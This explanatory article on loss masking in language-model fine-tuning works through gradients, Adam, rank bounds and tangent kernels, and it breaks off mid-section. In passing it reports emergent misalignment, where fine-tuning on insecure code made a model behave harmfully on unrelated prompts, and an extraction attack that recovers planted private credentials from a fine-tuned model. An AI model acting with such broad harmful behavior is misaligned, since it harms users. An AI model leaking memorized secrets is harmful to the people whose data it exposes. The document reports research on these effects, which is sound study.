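# Loss masking in fine-tuning: whether training on a few tokens changes only a small part of a language model

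## What is loss masking, and what does it restrict?

Loss masking trains a language model on only part of a text, though the model processes all of it. The training program scores the model's predictions at chosen positions and ignores the rest. Developers use it mostly in fine-tuning, when they further train a model that has already learned from an enormous body of text, using a smaller set of examples such as questions paired with good answers. The usual mask excludes the questions from the score and keeps the answers. Some newer methods also exclude parts of the answers, for example to keep the model from memorizing a password or learning a mistake in the data.

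A developer who wants to change only one behavior may hope that computing the loss on fewer tokens also changes less of the model. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the mask restricts, which is easiest to see by comparing masked training with ordinary training.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Training measures the model's error with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 4.61 for a probability of 0.01, and zero for a probability of 1.

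The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. After computing the loss, the training program works backward through the network and finds, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. These slopes together form the gradient. The program then moves every weight a little way against its slope:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

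This is one gradient step, and it normally makes the tokens in the example a little more probable. Pretraining repeats this step over trillions of tokens of general text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies it to example answers. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training tool, describes SFT as the simplest and most common way to adapt a language model to a dataset.

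In full fine-tuning every weight can move. That takes a great deal of memory for a large model, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W, learns two thin matrices B and A, and adds their scaled product to the original:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here r is the rank, the small dimension that B and A share, and α sets the scale of the change. Roitman (2026) calculates in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that, for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Under either method, the weight update, written ΔW, is the weights after training minus the weights before.

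### The masked loss

A loss mask gives each position t in the text a switch, m_t, which is either 0 or 1. The loss becomes

L = −( Σ m_t log p(y_t | earlier tokens) ) / Σ m_t

where y_t is the token at position t and both sums run over all positions. If m_t is 1, the prediction of y_t counts, and y_t is a supervised token. If m_t is 0, the term vanishes, and y_t is a context token: the model reads it, but nothing scores the prediction of it. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, use this form of the loss in experiments on how harmful behavior enters a model through fine-tuning.

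Training software copies the text's tokens to use as labels, the correct answers for training, and replaces those to be ignored with −100, a value the loss function skips. Hugging Face's trainer masks prompts this way by default when the data come as prompt-completion pairs, which gives completion-only loss. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) also assigns this value to answer tokens that its method classifies as noise. The same operation can therefore exclude the prompt or most of the answer.

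For example, Hugging Face's manual has the question "What color is the sky?" with the answer "It is blue." If each word and punctuation mark is one token, there are ten tokens, six in the prompt and four in the answer. We also assume that the model predicts "What" from a start marker, which is not shown in the table. The probabilities in the table are made up.

| t | Token | Probability | Loss | m_t, whole text | m_t, completion-only | m_t, two answer tokens |
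|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | color | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | is | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | the | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | sky | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | ? | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | It | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | is | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | blue | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | . | 0.70 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

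With no tokens masked, the loss is the average of all ten terms, 1.61. Completion-only loss averages the last four, giving (1.61 + 0.22 + 0.69 + 0.36) / 4 = 0.72. The two-token mask keeps only "It" and "blue", giving (1.61 + 0.69) / 2 = 1.15. The model is the same in all three cases, so training losses under different masks are not comparable. Each remaining term is still conditioned on all the preceding tokens. The term for "blue" is still −log p(blue | What color is the sky? It is), even though the two-token mask excludes seven of the eight tokens to the right of the bar from the loss.

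When the loss is divided by the number of supervised tokens, masking some tokens increases how much each remaining token contributes to the gradient. The token "blue" has a weight of 1/10 with no mask, 1/4 under completion-only loss and 1/2 under the two-token mask. Dividing by all ten tokens would keep its weight at 1/10, but the total training signal would shrink as more tokens were masked. PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss* divides by the number of non-ignored tokens by default, but it can return a sum instead, which also keeps each token's weight fixed. In *AlphaToken*, Liu, Wu and Du (2026) write their masked loss as a plain sum.

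PyTorch also averages the loss over all the supervised tokens in a batch. If the sky example shares a batch with one that has 396 supervised tokens, its four answer tokens together get one percent of the weight in that average. Fine-tuning usually uses an optimizer from the Adam family, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. This largely cancels a constant factor on the loss, but not the relative weights of the tokens within a batch.

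Loss weights don't have to be 0 or 1. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, studied fractional weights on the prompt. OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered this option, with a default weight of 0.01, until January 2024. At that weight, the six prompt tokens in the table would add 0.13 to a summed answer loss of 2.88.

### Deletion, gradient stopping and freezing

Three other operations also sound like "not training on" something, and people confuse them with loss masking. They differ in what they switch off.

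| Operation | Does the model read the token? | Does its own prediction count? | Can later losses send gradient through it? | Which weights can change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss masking | Yes | No | Yes | All trainable weights |
| Deleting the token | No | No | No | All trainable weights |
| Gradient stopping | Yes | A separate choice | No | All trainable weights |
| Freezing weights | Yes | Yes, unless masked | Yes | Only the unfrozen ones |

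Masking a token's loss differs from deleting the token, because a masked token still serves as context. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, describe each token as having two roles, one as a target that the model learns to predict and one as context for predicting what follows. A loss mask removes only the target role. They replaced a tenth of the tokens in a pretraining corpus with wrong words that fit the preceding text, and measured how much worse the trained model became on clean text. Masking the loss at exactly the corrupted positions recovered none of the damage. The masked GPT-2 model ended slightly worse than the unmasked one, and the masked and unmasked SmolLM2 models came out level. When they kept every loss term and instead marked the corrupted tokens in the input, the models recovered about 40 percent of the damage. This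 was a hard test for masking, because Yuan and colleagues had already found that plausible wrong words do more harm as context than as targets, and because the mask also removed a tenth of all the training targets.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested two ways to keep medical knowledge out of a model during pretraining. They either masked the loss on medical tokens or replaced each of those tokens with a placeholder. Masking keeps the sentences coherent, but the model may still form useful internal representations of the medical words. Using a placeholder prevents this by removing the words from the input, but it leaves gaps in the context.

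In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) compared ways of handling a fixed set of suspicious tokens in fine-tuning. They trained a 20-billion-parameter model on synthetic coding chats in which they had planted a hundred private values, such as account numbers and recovery credentials. After ordinary training, an attacker who saw roughly the first three quarters of a value and had 128 tries could approximately recover the rest for 66 percent of the values. Masking the loss on the suspicious tokens cut this to 2.3 percent, and the model solved 67 percent of the test coding tasks within five attempts. Dropping every chat that contained a suspicious token cut recovery to 2 percent, but the model solved only 28 percent of the tasks because just 293 chats remained.

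Another condition reversed the loss mask. The model still had to predict the private tokens, but later positions could not attend to them. Recovery fell here too, to 4 percent, presumably because the model never learned to continue a value from its opening part, as the attack requires. Coding success was 50 percent. Every condition except the loss mask and the ordinary run had only one training run, so the gap between 2 and 4 percent means little, but the much larger gap between 67 and 28 is more meaningful.

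A subtler mistake is to confuse loss masking with gradient stopping. Roitman writes that prompt tokens "provide context but receive no gradient", and many tutorials put it the same way. This is true of the prompt's own loss terms, but gradient from later tokens still passes through the computation at the prompt tokens. To predict "blue", the model uses what it computed at "sky", so the loss on "blue" sends gradient back through that computation to the weights that performed it. *EKLAV* (2026), a work on training models to reason, explains in an appendix that a masked token has no loss of its own, but losses on later answer tokens can still send gradient through its representation. Blocking that gradient requires a separate instruction in the code. A plain loss mask removes a token's processing from the backward pass only if no supervised token follows it. In the two-token mask above, this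 applies only to the last two tokens, "blue" and the period, as inputs.

Masking saves little computation. *Flatter Tokens are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training* (2026) reports no meaningful speedup from masking tokens, because the program must still run forward and backward through the layers over the full sequence. Hugging Face's trainer now skips the final step, which produces scores for the whole vocabulary, at masked positions. This reduces memory use at the output but doesn't change the computation in the rest of the network.

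Freezing keeps chosen weights fixed during training, regardless of positions in the text. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, applies the same weight matrices at every position, so no set of weights is reserved for the position of "blue", and masking the prompt doesn't protect any set of weights from updates. A developer can therefore choose the two settings independently, for example by freezing nine tenths of the weights while scoring every token, or by scoring only two tokens while leaving every weight trainable.

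### Few tokens, few weights, few behaviors

"Narrow" fine-tuning can thus mean that the loss covers few tokens, that few weights change, or that few behaviors change. The share of supervised tokens can be calculated from the loss mask before training starts. Subtracting the stored weights before training from those after gives ΔW, which shows how many weights changed. Finding out how many behaviors changed requires testing the model's outputs on inputs that were not used in training. An unintended change found in these tests is called an off-target change.

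Training on a small share of the tokens does not, by definition, mean changing only a small share of the weights. Even the loss on a single token, such as "blue", has a gradient with an entry for every trainable weight, and nothing in the formula sets those entries to zero. Some will be zero for incidental reasons, such as those for the input weights of vocabulary entries that never occur in the text. The mask determines which tokens' losses are added together, but doesn't limit which weights each loss can affect. LoRA trains few numbers, but their matrix product BA is generally nonzero in every cell, so adding it to the original weight matrix changes the whole matrix.

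A mask's effect on behavior is even less direct, since the model uses the changed weights on every later input, whatever the subject. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave harmfully on unrelated prompts, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. Masud and Parvez take this finding as their starting point. The training data was narrow in subject, but the answers had no special mask, so the finding is a reason for caution about narrow training in general rather than direct evidence about masks.

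In a second experiment, Tyagi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on code from ten synthetic users, each with a harmless stylistic habit such as adding unneeded parentheses. After ordinary training, the model reproduced a user's habit at least once in five attempts on 24 percent of test tasks. Masking the tokens that looked surprising in context cut this to 1.3 percent, while masking the same number of random tokens cut it only to 8.5 percent. Coding success was almost identical under the two masks. The model therefore learned different things from the two masked runs, even though both had the same number of supervised tokens.

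## How does the loss on one token change weights across the network?

Suppose a loss mask excludes every token except "blue" in "What color is the sky? It is blue." The model predicts "blue" at the second "is", after processing a start marker and eight tokens. The whole loss is −log p(blue). The backward pass starts from this loss and applies the chain rule to each step of the model's computation, from last to first.

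### From the loss to the last hidden state

At each position the model ends up with a vector of a few thousand numbers, the last hidden state h. It multiplies h by an output matrix, which holds one vector for every vocabulary entry, and gets one raw score, or logit, per entry. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, which gives the probabilities. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits gives a short formula:

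gradient on the logits = p − y

Here p is the list of predicted probabilities, and y is a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The model gave "blue" a probability of 0.5, so the gradient on its logit is −0.5. The gradient on every other logit equals that token's probability, so "gray", with a probability of 0.1, gets +0.1, and together these gradients add up to +0.5. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit for "blue" and lowers all the others. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so every logit gets some gradient, though most of these gradients are tiny. A token that the model already predicts well produces little gradient. For example, if the correct token has a probability of 0.99, the gradient on its logit is only −0.01.

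The list p − y then changes the output matrix by moving each token's vector along h in proportion to that token's value in p − y. It also determines the gradient on h, which is the sum of all the output vectors, each weighted by its token's value in p − y. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) shows that the correct token's vector, which has a negative weight, dominates this sum. A step against the gradient therefore moves h toward the vector for "blue".

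Much of p − y never gets past the output matrix. A vocabulary usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, and a vector with a few thousand numbers cannot represent that many independent changes. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) measured the loss of signal in five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Between 95 and 99 percent of the logit gradient's length lay in directions that the output matrix could not pass back. They also compared individual entries of the gradient before and after this loss in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where the entry for the correct token kept its sign. Godey and Artzi argue that the compression makes training much less efficient. In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) disputes this because the blocked part still trains the output matrix. Removing the blocked part from that matrix's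 update raised the validation loss of a very small model from 2.26 to 2.89. The two sides disagree about efficiency, but both accept that the output matrix gets the full signal about "blue" and the layers below it get a compressed one.

### Through attention to the context tokens

A transformer layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention lets a position use information from earlier ones. It computes a query vector at the current position and compares it with the key vectors at that position and every earlier one. This gives scores that add up to one, which are used as weights to average the positions' value vectors. Each layer has several of these attention mechanisms, called heads, running in parallel. The MLP processes each position separately, using two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Both parts add their output to a running hidden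 state. In the backward pass, this addition gives the gradient on h a direct route down to every layer at the second "is".

Attention is the only route to the other positions. Katz and Wolf (2024), in *Reversed Attention*, derive what the value vector at position j receives:

gradient on value j = Σ A_lj · e_l, summed over all positions l from j onward

A_lj is the attention score from position l to position j, and e_l is the error signal at position l. If a head at the second "is" has an attention score of 0.4 for "sky", then the value vector at "sky" receives 0.4 times the error at that "is", plus any contributions from other later positions. The loss mask sets where errors start, and the attention scores then determine which context tokens pass them on.

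The loss on one predicted token can also change which earlier tokens an attention head draws on, because gradients reach the queries and keys that determine the attention scores. Katz and Wolf gave a small GPT-2 model the prompt "Cherry tomato is a type of" and set "tomato" as the correct next token. In one of the heads with the largest gradients, the first token, a line break, had the highest attention scores. The gradient step would move the query at "of" closer to the key at "tomato" and away from the key at the line break.

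The same branching happens in each lower layer, so the signal from "blue" normally reaches all nine input positions well before the bottom of the network.

### The gradient of one weight matrix

Most of the weights sit in matrices that turn an input vector x into an output vector xW. Let x_i be the input to W at position i, and let δ_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to W's output there. The gradient of the matrix is then

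gradient of W = Σ x_iᵀ δ_i, summed over all positions

Each term is an outer product, a full table whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of x_i times the b-th number of δ_i. The sum covers every position that feeds into the loss, including positions whose own predictions are masked out.

A model with two positions, whose only trainable weights are a 2 × 2 matrix W, is small enough to work through by hand. The inputs are x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1), and W starts as the identity matrix. W turns each input into a hidden vector. A fixed attention step then gives position 2 the average of both hidden vectors, while position 1 keeps its own. The vocabulary has three tokens, with output vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0, 0). Position 1 is masked, so the loss is only on token A at position 2.

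1. After attention, position 2 has the vector (0.5, 0.5). The logits for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23.
2. Subtracting y = (1, 0, 0) gives p − y = (−0.62, 0.38, 0.23). The output vectors weighted by these numbers add up to (−0.62, 0.38). Token C contributes nothing because its output vector is zero.
3. Attention sends half of this error to each position, so δ₁ and δ₂ are both (−0.31, 0.19).
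4. The outer product for position 1 fills the first row of the gradient, and the one for position 2 fills the second. Both rows are (−0.31, 0.19).
5. A step of size 1 against the gradient changes the rows of W to (1.31, −0.19) and (0.31, 0.81).

All four entries of W have changed. The probability of A at position 2 rises from 0.38 to 0.49, which was the goal of the training. The probability of A at position 1 also rises, from 0.58 to 0.67, even though masking excluded that position's prediction from the loss. This happens because the error at position 2 propagated back through the hidden vector at position 1 and changed the row of W that produced that vector.

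### Rank, imprint and shift

The gradient in the example has two identical rows, so it equals a single outer product, (1, 1)ᵀ times (−0.31, 0.19). A matrix's rank is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it, so this gradient has rank one. Katz and colleagues prove in *Backward Lens* that a sequence of n tokens gives every matrix a gradient of rank n or lower, because the gradient is a sum of n outer products.

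They checked this on GPT-2 models and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using 100 short factual prompts from the CounterFact dataset. For each prompt, they set a new answer as the correct token, computed the loss on that token only, and ran one backward pass. In every layer but the last, the rank of the gradient equaled the number of tokens in the prompt more than 98.5 percent of the time. In the last layer's MLP, the rank was one. No attention step comes after that MLP, so only its output at the position making the supervised prediction affects the loss.

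For "blue", then, the gradient has a rank of at most nine in most matrices and one in the last MLP. With several supervised tokens, the limit in the last MLP and the output matrix is the number of supervised tokens. Lower down, the context tokens count too, so masking the prompt doesn't reduce the limit there. Both limits apply to one sequence, but a training step adds up the gradients of a whole batch, so the limits add up too. Sixteen examples of 500 tokens have 8,000 positions, and a limit of 8,000 adds no restriction for a matrix with 4,096 rows, whose rank cannot exceed 4,096 anyway. If each example has two supervised tokens, however, the limit in the last MLP is only 32.

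Katz and colleagues also describe what the outer products do inside an MLP, a mechanism they call "imprint and shift". The MLP's first matrix determines how strongly each of its neurons responds to an input. Training adds copies of the input x_i to some neurons and subtracts them from others, which imprints the input on the matrix. If the same input comes again after a step with learning rate η, the value going into neuron j has changed by

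−η · ‖x_i‖² · δ_i[j]

where ‖x_i‖² is the squared length of the input and δ_i[j] is the j-th number of δ_i. The second matrix determines what each neuron adds to the hidden state when it is active. Training subtracts δ_i from the neuron's output vector, scaled by how active the neuron was. On the same input, the neuron's contribution changes by −η times the square of its activity times the δ_i of the second matrix. A square is never negative, so this change always goes against δ_i, which in most layers means toward the correct token.

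They saw this by multiplying the vectors δ_i by the output matrix and looking at which vocabulary entries scored highest or lowest. For "Lionel Messi plays for", with "Paris" set as the new answer, the gradients in most upper layers corresponded to subtracting "Barcelona" and adding "Paris". In the lowest layers the vectors were harder to interpret.

The formulas assume that the input is the same as before. For a different input, the inner product of the old and new inputs replaces the squared length, so the change to the second matrix also pushes the output toward "Paris" on other prompts, to the extent that they activate the same neurons. The tangent kernel extends this measure of overlap from one matrix to the whole network.

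#### Where the gradient is largest

All positions contribute to the sum, but very unequally. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, Katz and colleagues found the largest vectors δ_i in two places. One was at the tokens naming the prompt's subject, in the first layers, and the other was at the last token of the prompt, around the second quarter of the layers. Nearly everywhere else the vectors were close to zero. In one layer of the smaller GPT-2 Medium, the Messi prompt gave these lengths for the MLP's second matrix:

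| Token | L | ion | el | Messi | plays | for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of δ_i | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.067 | 0.165 | 0.026 | 0.165 |

The supervised prediction is made at "for", but the error signal at "Messi", a context token, is just as large. The measurements show that a large part of the gradient can pass through a token whose own prediction has no loss. The prompts were all short statements of fact, and the new answer usually contradicted what the model had learned about the subject, so the concentration on subject tokens may be specific to this kind of text.

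Katz and colleagues then tested whether a single outer product could change a fact. They skipped the backward pass and added one to an MLP matrix of GPT-2 XL, built from the matrix's input at the last token and the output vector of the new answer. This produced the new answer for 99.4 percent of 1,000 facts, but accuracy on related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 11.2 to 6.0 percent. (The unedited model scores low because it often continues such prompts with words like "the".) ROME, an established editing method that also adds a rank-one change to one matrix, had the same success rate but left accuracy on the related facts at 10.9 percent. So two rank-one updates, each to a single matrix, can differ greatly in their off-target changes.

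### Diagonal and off-diagonal terms

The gradient that travels back through earlier positions has a particular role in training, which Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, isolate. They imagine that each position has its own copy of the weights, then add up the gradients of all the copies. With a loss mask included, the sum is

total gradient = Σ_j m_j Σ_{i ≤ j} g_ij

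where g_ij is the gradient of the loss at position j with respect to the weights as used at position i. The terms with i = j are the diagonal ones. They train a position's computation to serve its own prediction. The terms with i < j are off-diagonal, and they train earlier computation to serve later predictions.

Masking a prediction removes all of that prediction's terms but keeps the terms in which its position contributed to a later, supervised prediction. In the sky example, supervising the whole text gives 10 diagonal and 45 off-diagonal terms. Completion-only loss keeps 4 diagonal and 30 off-diagonal terms, and supervising only "blue" keeps 1 and 8. These counts don't measure the terms' sizes. Under a prompt mask, every prompt position except the last keeps only off-diagonal terms. The last position, "?", also keeps its diagonal term because it predicts the first answer token.

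In the two-position model, the second row of the gradient is the diagonal term and the first row is the off-diagonal term. Stopping the gradient at position 1 would leave the first row of W unchanged. The probability of A at position 2 would then rise to 0.44 instead of 0.49. At position 1 it would stay at 0.58, but only because x₁ and x₂ are perpendicular. Otherwise, the output at position 1 would change even with the gradient stopped there, because both positions use the same matrix.

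#### Training without the off-diagonal terms

Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether language models compute things at one position purely because later positions will need them, which they call pre-caching. The alternative, which they call breadcrumbs, is that features useful for the next token happen to be useful later as well. To separate the two, they trained models without the off-diagonal terms. In this myopic training, a form of gradient stopping, later losses send no gradient into earlier hidden states. (The matrices that compute keys and values do still learn from earlier tokens, because Wu and colleagues count them as part of the later position's computation.)

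They first built an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. Each position receives a random number x. Usually the correct output is x itself, but with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers. A small network does best if it computes and stores each sine when the number arrives, even though the output at that position doesn't depend on it. Two-layer transformers reached the losses below, which are divided by p. On the same scale, a model that always outputs zero would score 1.26.

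| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models nearly solved the task, and their first layer contained the sines. The myopic models did little better than outputting zero. Off-diagonal gradients can therefore teach a model a computation that doesn't help at the position where it happens.

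The off-diagonal terms mattered much less in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on short passages. The cross-entropy loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a model that could not use earlier tokens. Myopic training thus kept about 94 percent of the benefit of context. But when they further trained Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training widened with model size. Arithmetic also depended on the off-diagonal terms. A GPT-2 model multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit number was right 99 percent of the time after ordinary training and 26 percent after myopic training.

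The small gap for ordinary text is weak evidence about masked fine-tuning, because that experiment supervised every token. A myopic model still learned to process "sky" by predicting what comes after it. Under completion-only loss, every prompt position except the last lacks this diagonal term, and all the training signal at the prompt comes from predicting the answer. The same caution applies to a measurement on Pythia-410M, where the diagonal part of the gradient consistently had a larger norm than the off-diagonal part throughout pretraining.

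Another of their experiments is closer to loss masking. They padded the numbers in multiplication problems with extra zeros. These zeros are easy to predict, so the model learns very little from the loss on them and has to learn any useful computation at their positions from the loss on later tokens. Doubling the padded length improved the accuracy of ordinary models, but reduced that of myopic models from 39 to 5 percent on products of two five-digit numbers. Evidently, a model can learn to compute useful information for later positions even at positions with almost no learning signal of their own.

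### What Adam does to small gradients

Most of the entries in these gradients are small. With plain gradient descent, also called SGD, small entries mean small changes: if one weight has a gradient of 0.3 and another has 0.0003, the first moves a thousand times as far. Adam, the usual optimizer for fine-tuning, evens out much of this difference. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, define its step with two running averages for every weight, m for the gradient and v for its square:

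step = −learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

The constant ε, 10⁻⁸ by default, prevents division by zero. On the first step, after a correction for the averages starting at zero, m equals the gradient and √v equals its absolute value. Their ratio is almost exactly +1 or −1, so both weights move by the full learning rate. Later steps are smaller for weights whose gradient keeps changing sign, because the positive and negative values cancel in m but not in v. A weight with a small but steady gradient still moves by close to the learning rate at each step.

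Even a context token that contributes little to the gradient can therefore cause sizable changes in weights that receive no stronger gradient from elsewhere. In the two-position model, Adam's first step would move all four entries of W by the same amount, although the gradients in the two columns differ by a factor of 1.6.

Adam can also raise the rank of an update, which is one reason Katz and colleagues restricted their analysis to plain gradient descent. For example, a gradient matrix with rows (3, 1, −1), (1, −1, −3) and (5, 3, 1) has rank two. Adam's first step keeps only the signs, so the rows become (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, −1) and (1, 1, 1), and the rank rises to three. Keeping only the signs doesn't change the rank of a single outer product, but it generally does change the rank of a sum of several.

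Measurements on real networks fit this account. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) compares Adam and SGD for training CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on a few examples per category. Relative to the size of the weights, Adam's first update was about a hundred times as large as SGD's. The updates still differed after Adam's was scaled down to the same overall size. On one dataset, some blocks of the text network changed about a quarter as much as under SGD, and others nearly twice as much.

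The best comparison for language models comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards for its own answers. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on mathematics with four optimizers and counted the weights that changed by more than 0.00001.

| Optimizer | Scales each weight's step? | Weights changed | Average effective rank of ΔW |
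|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Yes | 8.7% | 88 |
| RMSProp | Yes | 13.5% | 85 |
| SGD with momentum | No | 0.01% | 26 |
| SGD | No | 0.01% | 26 |

AdamW is the usual variant of Adam, and RMSProp is roughly Adam without the average m. The effective rank is the number of independent directions needed to account for 99 percent of a matrix's squared size. AdamW and SGD reached nearly the same average score on six benchmarks, 55.6 and 55.8, yet AdamW changed several hundred times as many weights. The results in the table depend mainly on whether the optimizer scales by √v, since momentum made almost no difference. Mukherjee and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with SFT, but found that √v varied about 22 times as much between weights in an SFT run as in a reinforcement learning run, so Adam's scaling probably changes the update more in SFT.

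The percentages in the table are far below 100 because the program's number format for weights rounds away many small updates. The gradients themselves have few zeros. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found a nonzero gradient for about 99 percent of the parameters at each step of reinforcement learning. Their batches contained many answers, but the gradient from a single supervised token also has few zeros. Below the last layer, the gradient of the loss on "blue" for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is a sum of at most nine outer products. Nine pairs of vectors hold about 74,000 numbers, and these determine all 16.8 million entries of the gradient. An entry is exactly zero only if its nine products are all zero or cancel out. The gradient of a masked loss can therefore have very low rank and still be nonzero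 for nearly every weight.

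## Why does training on one text change predictions on another?

A model uses the same weights for every text, so a training step that makes "blue" more probable after a question about the sky also changes other predictions. How much a prediction changes depends on how closely its gradient aligns with the gradient that produced the step.

### The first-order rule

Call the supervised token u, and let ∇ log p(u) be the list of slopes of its log-probability, one for each trainable weight. The loss is −log p(u), so plain gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weights by

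Δθ = η ∇ log p(u)

Now take a token o in some other text. If the step is small, each weight changes log p(o) by its slope times the distance it moved. Adding this up over all the weights gives

Δ log p(o) ≈ η ⟨∇ log p(o), ∇ log p(u)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. This inner product is the tangent kernel. If it is positive, training on u makes o more probable, and if it is negative, less probable. Swapping the two tokens doesn't change the kernel, so one example affects another exactly as much as the other would affect it, as Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*.

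We can check the rule on the two-position model from the previous section, where training on token A at position 2 also made A more probable at position 1. The gradient of log p(A) at position 2 has two identical rows, (0.31, −0.19), and the gradient at position 1 has the rows (0.42, −0.21) and (0, 0). Their inner product is 0.17, so the rule predicts that the log-probability at position 1 will rise by 0.17. It actually rises by 0.15, as the probability goes from 0.576 to 0.670. With a step a tenth as large, the rule predicts a rise of 0.0171 and the actual rise is 0.0169. The error shrinks with the square of the step size.

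The rule in this form assumes plain gradient descent. With Adam, the optimizer's step replaces the second gradient in the product, so the product is no longer symmetric and weights with small gradients count for more.

### Three factors, and where the mask enters

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the rule into three factors:

change in log-probabilities at o ≈ −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u)

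G(u) is the error term, the list p − y from the previous section. It sets the direction and strength of the push, and it shrinks as the model learns the token.

K(o, u) is the same tangent kernel, written for the logits. It is a matrix with a row for each vocabulary entry at o and a column for each entry at u. Each cell holds the inner product of the gradients of the row's logit and the column's logit. Multiplying the matrix by the errors at u, and then by −η, gives the changes in the logits at o.

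The softmax term A(o) subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the probabilities at o, from each logit's change. If every logit at o rises by the same amount, the result is zero, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls the three factors prediction gap, similarity and normalization, and compares the gap to a mechanical force that the other two shape before it acts on the prediction.

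An answer has many tokens, so the changes add up over positions. With a loss mask, the sum becomes

change at o ≈ −η · A(o) · Σ m_t K(o, t) G(t)

The switch m_t multiplies the error term. Setting it to zero removes the error at that position but doesn't change the kernel, which depends only on the texts and the current weights. If a developer masks nine tenths of an answer, nine tenths of the terms disappear, but each remaining term affects other texts at least as much as before. Masking protects the prediction at o only to the extent that it removes terms that would have disturbed it. Because the terms can have opposite signs, it can also make the change at o larger by removing terms that would have offset the others.

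Freezing weights changes the other factor, the kernel. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) write the kernel as a sum with one term for each trained layer, so freezing a layer removes its term. Gradient stopping also changes the kernel, because it removes part of the gradient.

### A case with only the output matrix

The kernel is easy to calculate if training changes only the output matrix. The hidden states then stay fixed, and the kernel reduces to a single number, the inner product of the two hidden states:

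change in logits at o = −η (h_o · h_u)(p − y)

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, and the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.2 after "The sea is", "green" 0.3 and "gray" 0.5. Training on "blue" with a step size of 1 starts from the error list (−0.8, 0.3, 0.5). Let "The lake is" have a hidden state whose inner product with that of "The sea is" is 0.9, and let "Her car is" have one of 0.1. The logit of "blue" then rises by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 after the first of these prompts, and by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 after the other. If all three prompts start from the same probabilities, the results are:

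| Prompt | Inner product with "The sea is" | Rise in the logit of "blue" | Probability of "blue" before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sea is (trained) | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| The lake is | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Her car is | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The calculation does not depend on whether "blue" is a good answer for the lake or the car. Masking "blue" would prevent all three changes, but no mask can teach the model "blue" for the sea without changing its prediction for the lake, because the 0.9 comes from the hidden states. Separating the two predictions would require more training examples about lakes or a change in the hidden states.

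### Which unseen answers rise and fall

Ren and Sutherland tested their account on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 questions with preferred answers, computing the loss only on the answers, and did this separately for two datasets. Every 25 training steps, they measured the probability the model assigned to various responses to 500 of the training questions. Most of these responses never appeared in training.

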